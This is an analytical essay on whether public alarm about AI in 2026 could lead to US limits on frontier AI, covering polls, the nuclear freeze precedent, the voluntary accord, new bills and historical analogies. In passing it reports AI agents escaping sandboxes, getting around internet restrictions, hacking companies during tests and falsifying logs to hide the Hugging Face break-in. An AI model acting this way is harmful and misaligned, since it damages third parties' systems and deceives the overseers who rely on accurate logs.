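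In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are wealthier, better educated and more urban than the population, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products, so the answers are weak evidence of what Chinese people think of superintelligence. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that China's leaders face little popular pressure to slow AI down. If American voters will accept a slowdown only when China joins it, the decision rests largely with the Chinese government, which does not face competitive elections.

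### How much AI weighs with voters

Salience, the weight an issue has in people's votes, is harder to measure than opinion. Before the November 2026 elections, groups that wanted limits on AI said the issue would affect how people voted, and industry-backed groups denied it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses two October polls in which AI hardly registered, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses a third. Two other polls seemed to show the opposite: NBC's exit poll, covered in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and a think-tank poll, described in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*.

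| What pollsters asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue for your vote, in your own words | New York Times and Siena, October 2026 | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| The most important problem facing the country | Reuters and Ipsos, October 2026 | 3% chose AI |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October 2026 | 3% chose AI data centres |
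| How much data centres mattered in your vote for Congress | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| Whether 2028 presidential candidates need a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection | Rainey Center | 81% essential or important |

The share of people who seem to care ranges from under 1% to 81%, mostly because the polls use different kinds of questions. People who have to name one issue often name the economy, as 22% did in the New York Times poll, while people who rate each issue on a list can call all of them important. Sources also describe the exit poll figure differently. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* describes the 56% as voters for whom "AI and data centers" were crucial or major, while Reason writes of AI data centres, and Nazzaro and Frazin of data centres alone. The figure is safest read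 as a measure of feeling about data centres.

Gallup has asked Americans for decades to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so its answers can be compared across periods. The Reuters question is roughly equivalent. AI's 3% in the Reuters poll is far below the 64% who named war in 1959, but it is higher than almost anyone would have expected when ChatGPT appeared, and it put AI above education.

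A small group of voters can matter if its members vote on one issue. Suppose 3,000 of a district's 100,000 voters care most about AI, and half of them would normally vote for the candidate who opposes limits. If 1,000 of those 1,500 switch sides, the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. Hashim and colleagues make this argument by comparing AI to gun safety and abortion, which have rarely been most voters' top issue but have had committed single-issue blocs.

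It is unclear whether any of this happened in 2026. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all of them negative, so they evidently thought the subject would win votes. But Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to campaign on. Another possible explanation is that voters cared more about something else.

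Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the best evidence for an effect on the midterm vote. The article, by survey researchers, reports their August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. It could still come from something they didn't measure, such as anger about prices, and a single survey cannot show that anyone changed their vote. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

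Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in a personal essay the day after the election that AI was already the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential race (*2028*, 2026). OpenAI wants to influence what candidates propose, and no poll from autumn 2026 supports his claim yet.

### Bills, jobs or loss of control

Voters who oppose data centres may have very different reasons from people who fear superintelligence. *Reason* says the main worry is higher electricity prices. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a fear of job losses and rising energy costs. The August survey is more informative because it let people explain their views. Among respondents, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10% utility bills. Losing control of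 AI was not among the main categories, although some of the 13% who expressed general distrust may have had it in mind. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

When pollsters raise the subject, however, many people say they fear losing control of AI. Most Americans told CBS in September that they worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Voters who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres near them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Distrust of AI may make people oppose the buildings, or a noisy building nearby may make them distrust AI.

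The reasons matter because each suggests a different remedy. A state could address most of the concerns people volunteered in the August survey by making developers pay for their own electricity, recycle their water and build away from houses, and companies could still go on training more capable models. Similarly, public pressure over nuclear weapons faded after the 1963 test ban removed the fallout. The comparison is imperfect, because a moratorium on data centres does limit frontier AI if companies have nowhere else to build. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. Job losses would be harder to remedy without limiting the technology, so a campaign that linked them to the pace of development might keep its supporters longer.

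### When opinion moves policy

In a 2003 review of research on public opinion and policy, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that opinion has a substantial effect, that the effect is larger on issues the public considers important, and that it remains after accounting for interest groups and elites. He later argued that such estimates are too high, because researchers mostly study issues the public cares about. Politicians have less to lose by ignoring a majority on issues that few people follow.

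*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with policy on 39 questions across the American states. It found that states were much more likely to adopt a policy when more of their residents wanted it, but that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both can happen if, for example, states adopt a policy only when support passes 65%. More support then makes adoption likelier, but states with support between 50% and 65% lack a policy that most of their residents want. Policy matched the majority more often on issues that drew more public attention.

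Majorities that want a policy changed get their way less often than majorities that want it kept. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in US federal policy between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80% of Americans favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. They also found that organised interests and wealthy citizens had much more influence than ordinary voters, though critics reply that wealthy and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. Slowing AI would be a policy change with well-funded opponents. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry-backed group Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A president who opposes it can also veto it.

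Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, from *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), helps explain why demand for a policy can disappear without anyone changing their values. Pollsters often ask whether the government does too much or too little. The answer, R, depends on the gap between the level of policy people prefer, P*, and the level they think they have, P:

R = P* − P

Suppose people want limits on AI at level 6 out of 10 and the present level is 1, so the gap, R, is 5. If Congress passed a disclosure law that raised the present level to 3, R would fall to 3. Pollsters would report less demand for regulation, even though people still wanted level 6. If an alarming incident then raised their preferred level to 8, R would return to 5.

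Polls on AI's pace work similarly, since people who answer "too fast" are comparing the speed they see with the speed they would like. AI has sped up since 2023, so if people's preferred speed had stayed the same, the share answering "too fast" should have grown, but it hasn't clearly done so. People may be getting used to the pace, or they may not follow AI closely enough to notice the change. The model also implies that a modest law, or even a voluntary accord that voters mistake for a law, could reduce the pressure for a stronger law.

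Public pressure can also fade. Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which an alarmed public loses interest as it learns what a solution would require and realises that some of its own members benefit from the problem. The agencies and laws created during the alarm continue to address the problem after attention fades.

Downs thought public interest was most likely to fade when the problem harms only a minority, when its causes benefit many people, and when it stops being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. Few people have yet lost a job to it, and 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week, according to Harbath. AI may not meet the third, because companies keep releasing new systems and new incidents keep occurring. Downs also expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in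 most issues, because pollution was visible, as data centres are, and had obvious culprits.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s is a good test of what a large majority can achieve against a president who disagrees. Irreplaceable, the group that wants to halt frontier AI, takes it as a model. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and each side would have to stop only if the other did.

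President Reagan's military build-up helped the nuclear freeze campaign grow. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on arms fell from more than half in 1980 to under a third in 1982. Wlezien's model would predict this fall, since people who had wanted more defence were now getting it. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. That autumn, voters supported the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it.

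Polls in the early 1980s regularly put support for a nuclear freeze at around 70%. But support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat undetected or come out stronger, and Reagan said a freeze would allow this. Majority support for slowing AI may fall in the same way if voters come to believe that China would carry on.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected the nuclear freeze by 204 votes to 202. On 4 May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, it passed a version by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and opponents had added an amendment that would end the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not soon agree on reductions. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that October, and the two countries never adopted one.

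Voters didn't punish Reagan for opposing the nuclear freeze. In 1984 his opponent, Walter Mondale, supported it, and Reagan won 49 states with about 59% of the vote. If 70% of voters supported the freeze, at least 29% of all voters must have supported it and still voted for Reagan (70 + 59 − 100), which is about half of his voters. Many of them presumably cared more about the recovering economy. The same reasoning applies to AI. People who tell pollsters they want AI slowed may still vote for a candidate who disagrees, because they like other things about that candidate.

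Historians disagree about whether the freeze campaign influenced later arms control. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that it helped bring the Reagan administration to the talks on strategic weapons that began in June 1982. That year Reagan also began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. Wittner, who also credits campaigners with much of the 1963 treaty, thinks the worldwide movement helped bring about the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Sceptics reply that Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons and planned to negotiate once he had rearmed. They give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, after the campaign had lost most of its energy. The campaign probably affected when Reagan negotiated, and how he talked about nuclear war, more than it affected the final agreement.

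### How far AI opinion resembles support for the freeze

Both majorities, roughly two-thirds of Americans or more, wanted a slowdown, though many wanted it only if a rival slowed down too. In both cases the economy mattered more to their vote, and the president disagreed with them. On this evidence, public opinion on AI is strong enough to make candidates change what they say and perhaps to get a symbolic resolution through one chamber of Congress, but probably not enough by itself to get a binding limit on frontier AI past a hostile president.

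AI's opponents have some advantages that the nuclear freeze campaign lacked. Only the president could negotiate a freeze with Moscow, so the state referendums were advisory. City councils, states and Congress can bind AI companies directly, and the local votes on data centres in 2026 had legal force. Some leading AI developers are also asking for a slower pace, whereas MX missile makers never asked the government to buy fewer missiles. But the freeze campaign had one clear demand, while people unhappy about AI want different things, from cheaper electricity to a ban on superintelligence. If they united behind one of these demands, cheaper electricity would be the easiest to win.

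## What alarms about AI have changed in policy so far

Governments responded to two waves of alarm about AI between late 2022 and December 2026, one in 2023 and one in 2026, and turned towards deregulation between them. Within months of each wave, politicians were talking about AI differently and new venues had taken up the subject. Binding rules came less often, and the main American one lasted less than fifteen months.

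### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading company paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

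The letter didn't bring a pause, but it probably helped change how politicians saw AI. Before 2023 most of them discussed it in terms of jobs, bias and competitiveness. By that autumn, governments were discussing whether people might lose control of it. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test frontier models.

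In the United States, seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to have their models tested internally and externally before release. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used a Korean War-era law to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a model.

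The European Union's AI Act is the only law of this wave that has lasted. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared during negotiations, legislators added duties for the companies that make such models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with self-regulation, but negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The act gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers and to make them restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

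Europe's rules probably survived because legislators were already considering a bill when the alarm came. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had a proposal ready, and they only had to extend it. Congress had no comparable bill, so Biden issued an executive order, which his successor could revoke alone.

### The turn towards deregulation

The American retreat began before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the three most significant state bills that followed focused on transparency and left out liability. California, New York and Illinois later passed laws of this narrower kind.

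Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The policy image of AI had changed because an election brought in new officials, not because any event had made AI look safer. The new officials preferred to present AI as a race with China rather than a shared danger.

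Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it in less than 24 hours. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban. Opponents of the industry still cite this vote as a sign of what Congress might do. But the vote imposed no rule on any company, and Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and the rights of musicians. The vote mattered because it left states free to regulate AI, and most later American rules on frontier AI came from them.

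In December 2025 Trump tried another way to stop states from regulating AI. He ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a fellow Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states". State legislators kept introducing AI bills, and by July 2026 they had introduced more than 1,800 in 46 states, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most of these bills had little to do with frontier models.

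Companies also went back on promises from the first wave. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company is under most pressure to break such a promise when a competitor is close behind, so the new version drops the commitment when it would have mattered most. Amodei's appeal seven months later for a slower pace across the industry is consistent with this change, since he was asking for limits that would bind his competitors too.

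### Does the government now approve models before release?

The Trump administration began to intervene in frontier AI before the Hugging Face break-in. New models had become good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as an apparent reaction to cybersecurity risks.

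The administration was also using compulsory powers. It had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the start of July, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff. Later that month CNBC reported that officials were choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told the network that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

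The official and the unnamed sources could both be right. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

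The evidence suggests that in early December 2026 no American statute required government approval before an AI model's release, but the makers of the strongest models had reason to seek it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring such approval would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants the Energy Department to test advanced models, told Roll Call in September that the administration was doing "some of this informally".

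The arrangement seems to rely on companies' reluctance to refuse the government, backed by export controls that officials could impose again. Outsiders won't learn how voluntary it is until a company releases a model against the government's wishes. The controls apply to finished models and who may use them, and nothing known about the framework would stop a company from training a more powerful model and using it internally. People who fear self-improving AI see much of the danger in that internal use.

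### The break-ins and the companies' pauses

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own agent had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI reported further escapes in September.

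OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training and testing that let its most capable models use tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for release in October.

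These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop anything. They are only weak evidence that companies would accept a long halt, because most lasted weeks and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic were also fixing faults in their own test systems, which they would have wanted to do even if they expected to keep racing. Shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI more than the earlier pauses, because the company gave up revenue while competitors kept selling.

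The alarm grew in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". After Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman in agreeing with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

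Trump rejected the appeals two days after Amodei made his. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont and Philip Morris had both asked for regulation, but neither expected it to bankrupt them. Trump also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The House had one week left before it adjourned for the election, and Speaker Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

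### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, to keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and to hire outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone in the opposite direction from its June order.

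The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
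| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The accord resembles the promises seven companies made to Biden in 2023, but adds auditors, board reviews and deadlines. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. The company also chooses the auditor, and only the company can decide to stop a model the auditor finds dangerous. Audits could still matter later by giving Congress or a court a record of what a company knew and when.

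On the day he signed the accord, Trump also tried to change AI's image by ordering the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He had said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the same weeks, critics were seeking to ban what they called "superintelligence".

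On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on whether existing laws are adequate. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton had already rejected a pause and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms. He said the government would promote both AI and safety, as it had with aviation. But American regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground it afterwards. If Clayton followed his own comparison, he would recommend much stronger powers than the accord contains.

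### The November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats on 3 November, according to Lau and colleagues. They also took six governorships from Republicans and gained full control of government in six more states. Since states have written most American rules on frontier AI, the state results may change policy sooner than the congressional results.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico, 2026) describes the election result as a repudiation of the AI industry. In Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, Democrats who campaigned on unease about them beat Republican incumbents. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where her party needed it. But the article also mentions strong national headwinds against Republicans, who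 lost seats where AI was hardly an issue. The evidence that AI itself moved votes is thin, as the polls on its importance to voters suggest.

The campaign groups funded by the AI industry had a mixed record. In a Bloomberg count of the two main networks, published by NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million.

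These win rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race of the general election, two groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First also lost its largest contest, a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, who helped write the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The man who beat Bores also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's victory there may not have gained it an ally.

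Leading the Future's supporters were less enthusiastic by the end. Bloomberg reported that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one, so a few grateful senators could help the industry more than the results suggest.

Voters also decided directly on data centres, though published counts differ. Bloomberg reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that more than 40 measures passed. Stan's figure, that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, is the most useful because it includes the one that failed. The others may count cities differently or include measures that her source left out. The Cato Institute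 (2026), which favours light regulation, reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures ban or suspend construction, while others only change zoning or require an extra approval.

Data centres are the one part of AI policy where a changed image, a new venue and binding rules arrived together. Many politicians had promoted them as investment, but they soon came to look like a burden, and voters restricted them. Congress may follow by addressing electricity costs, the easiest complaint to satisfy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. None of these measures limits what a company may train. Some of the restricted construction could also move abroad. According to Cato, Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

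### What the new bills would let the government stop

By December 2026 Congress had several bills that would give the government power over frontier models themselves. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft on 4 June, six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who lead the Democrats' left wing in Congress, introduced a ban on superintelligence. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act after the election. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act.

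| Bill | What the government could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model; growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Most powers begin only after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Outside organisations do the testing, not the government |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Development, release or internal use that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | No binding federal safety standards |
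| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development until a new department has written rules | Depends on Congress creating a federal department |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the first three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or what goes into developing them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agent harmed Hugging Face.

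The bill's timetable is its main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other powers would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the limits on the pace of development would apply from about the end of 2028.

The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban more, and sooner. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some current models might already meet a broad reading of that list, in which case the bill would ban existing products as well as future technology. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the two sponsors but said it preferred "a more measured approach".

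The bills also differ from earlier proposals in how they treat state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. The Senate had rejected a ten-year block on state AI laws only 17 months earlier. Supporters of regulation have since won agreement among the bills' sponsors that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, but the White House and the industry have not agreed.

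The 56 Democratic senators would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revised bill. Democrats may be able to win over four Republican senators, but getting 31 Republican representatives to vote against their own president would be a far larger change.

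Supporters have also begun to prepare for the next incident. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties. Its founders want it to quickly find out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress. This addresses one of Leicht's worries, that officials may not recognise AI's part in a disaster, but members of Congress would depend on companies for most of the evidence.

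### A punctuation, the beginning of one, or neither

A sceptic can make a strong case that very little has changed. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, no federal law had stopped an American company from training a frontier model. Trump opposes any slowdown, and his appointee Clayton has rejected a pause. Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, which Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process". November's binding votes dealt with land, water and electricity. Cato points to a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues, and expects the White House to resist any broad law.

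The autumn's most sweeping binding rule on AI also supports the sceptic, because it was aimed at China. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips that overseas data centres would use to serve Chinese companies. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes it as the administration's most significant export control on AI to date. Officials had almost certainly begun work on the rule before the report, since eighteen days is too short to write one. Still, the administration was ready to bind the industry when the danger was a rival, though it would accept only a voluntary accord after American companies' AI agents broke into other people's systems.

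The sceptic's account fits Congress better than the executive branch. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's requirement that companies report their tests. By July 2026, according to CNBC, his officials were deciding who could use the newest models. If that is right, it counts as a sudden reversal, because within 18 months Trump had changed a position he had defended. The change came from a demonstration of what the models could do to computer systems, without an election forcing it. The new policy covers only access to finished models, and Trump could undo it as easily as he cancelled Biden's order.

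Alarm about AI has not yet produced a sudden shift in US federal law. The events of 2026 could be the beginning of one, but 2023 also looked like a beginning. By December 2023, the image of AI had changed, China had joined an international summit on AI, the United States had an executive order, and the EU had agreed on binding rules. The executive order was revoked in January 2025. In the one case that can be checked so far, a wave of alarm followed by new institutions did not lead to lasting American limits on AI.

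The second wave of alarm has some advantages over the first. Voters in dozens of places have now acted on their dislike of the industry, several states have laws in force, and members of Congress have written detailed bills. But the United States has not yet had a president and a Congress who favour regulation at the same time. The president in 2023 favoured some regulation but Congress passed none, and the Congress of 2027 seems willing to regulate but will face a president who isn't. To become law, the bills need either support from both or a large number of Republicans who decide that opposing limits has become the riskier position.

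## Would a reversal come in time, reach every rival and last?

Even if enough Republicans changed their minds and Congress passed a limit on frontier AI, the limit would have to take effect before AI became too hard to control, restrain developers in other countries and survive the next government. Earlier reversals faced these problems too, but AI differs from each precedent in ways that affect all three.

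### How AI compares with the precedents

| | Nuclear test ban | Ozone-depleting chemicals | American tobacco | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fallout in rain, milk and teeth | A hole in the ozone layer | Illness, decades after people start smoking | Break-ins and data centres, but no catastrophe |
| Clear cause | Yes | Disputed until 1988 | Known by 1964, though many blamed smokers | Clear only if someone can trace the system |
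| Substitute | Underground tests | Other chemicals, about five years from market | None as popular | Disputed |
| Who had to agree | Three governments | Two dozen governments at first | Four large manufacturers and the states | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Share of the economy | Very small | Small | Large in a few states | Large and growing |
| Verification | Easy in the air, hard underground | Fairly easy, since the gases show up in air samples | Easy, since governments tax sales | Feasible for large sites, hard for small ones and for research |
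| Does a late stop still help? | Yes, new fallout ends | Yes, over decades | Yes, at any age | Disputed |

By late 2026 AI had visibly caused some harm, but not the catastrophe its critics fear most. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The case for expecting a catastrophe still rests on forecasts, as the case against CFCs did before 1985.

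OpenAI identified its own agent after the Hugging Face break-in, but governments can't count on every company to do the same. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each have to make their companies report serious incidents before the two governments could reliably warn each other.

People disagree about whether safer AI counts as a substitute for more powerful AI. Most customers want a tool that writes code or answers questions, and a limit on new models would leave them the present ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to let people keep using models while restricting the training of new ones. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. A model's answers would fit through the slow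 connection, but the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several groups would not. Rules can also speed up the search for substitutes, as they did with CFCs.

CFC substitutes did the same job as CFCs. A weaker AI model can do the job for most customers, but not for companies and governments racing towards superintelligence, which want the very abilities that make it dangerous. A true substitute for them would be equally able and reliably safe. None exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart think that governments may remain unable to verify many important properties of a model, because the science of testing is still young.

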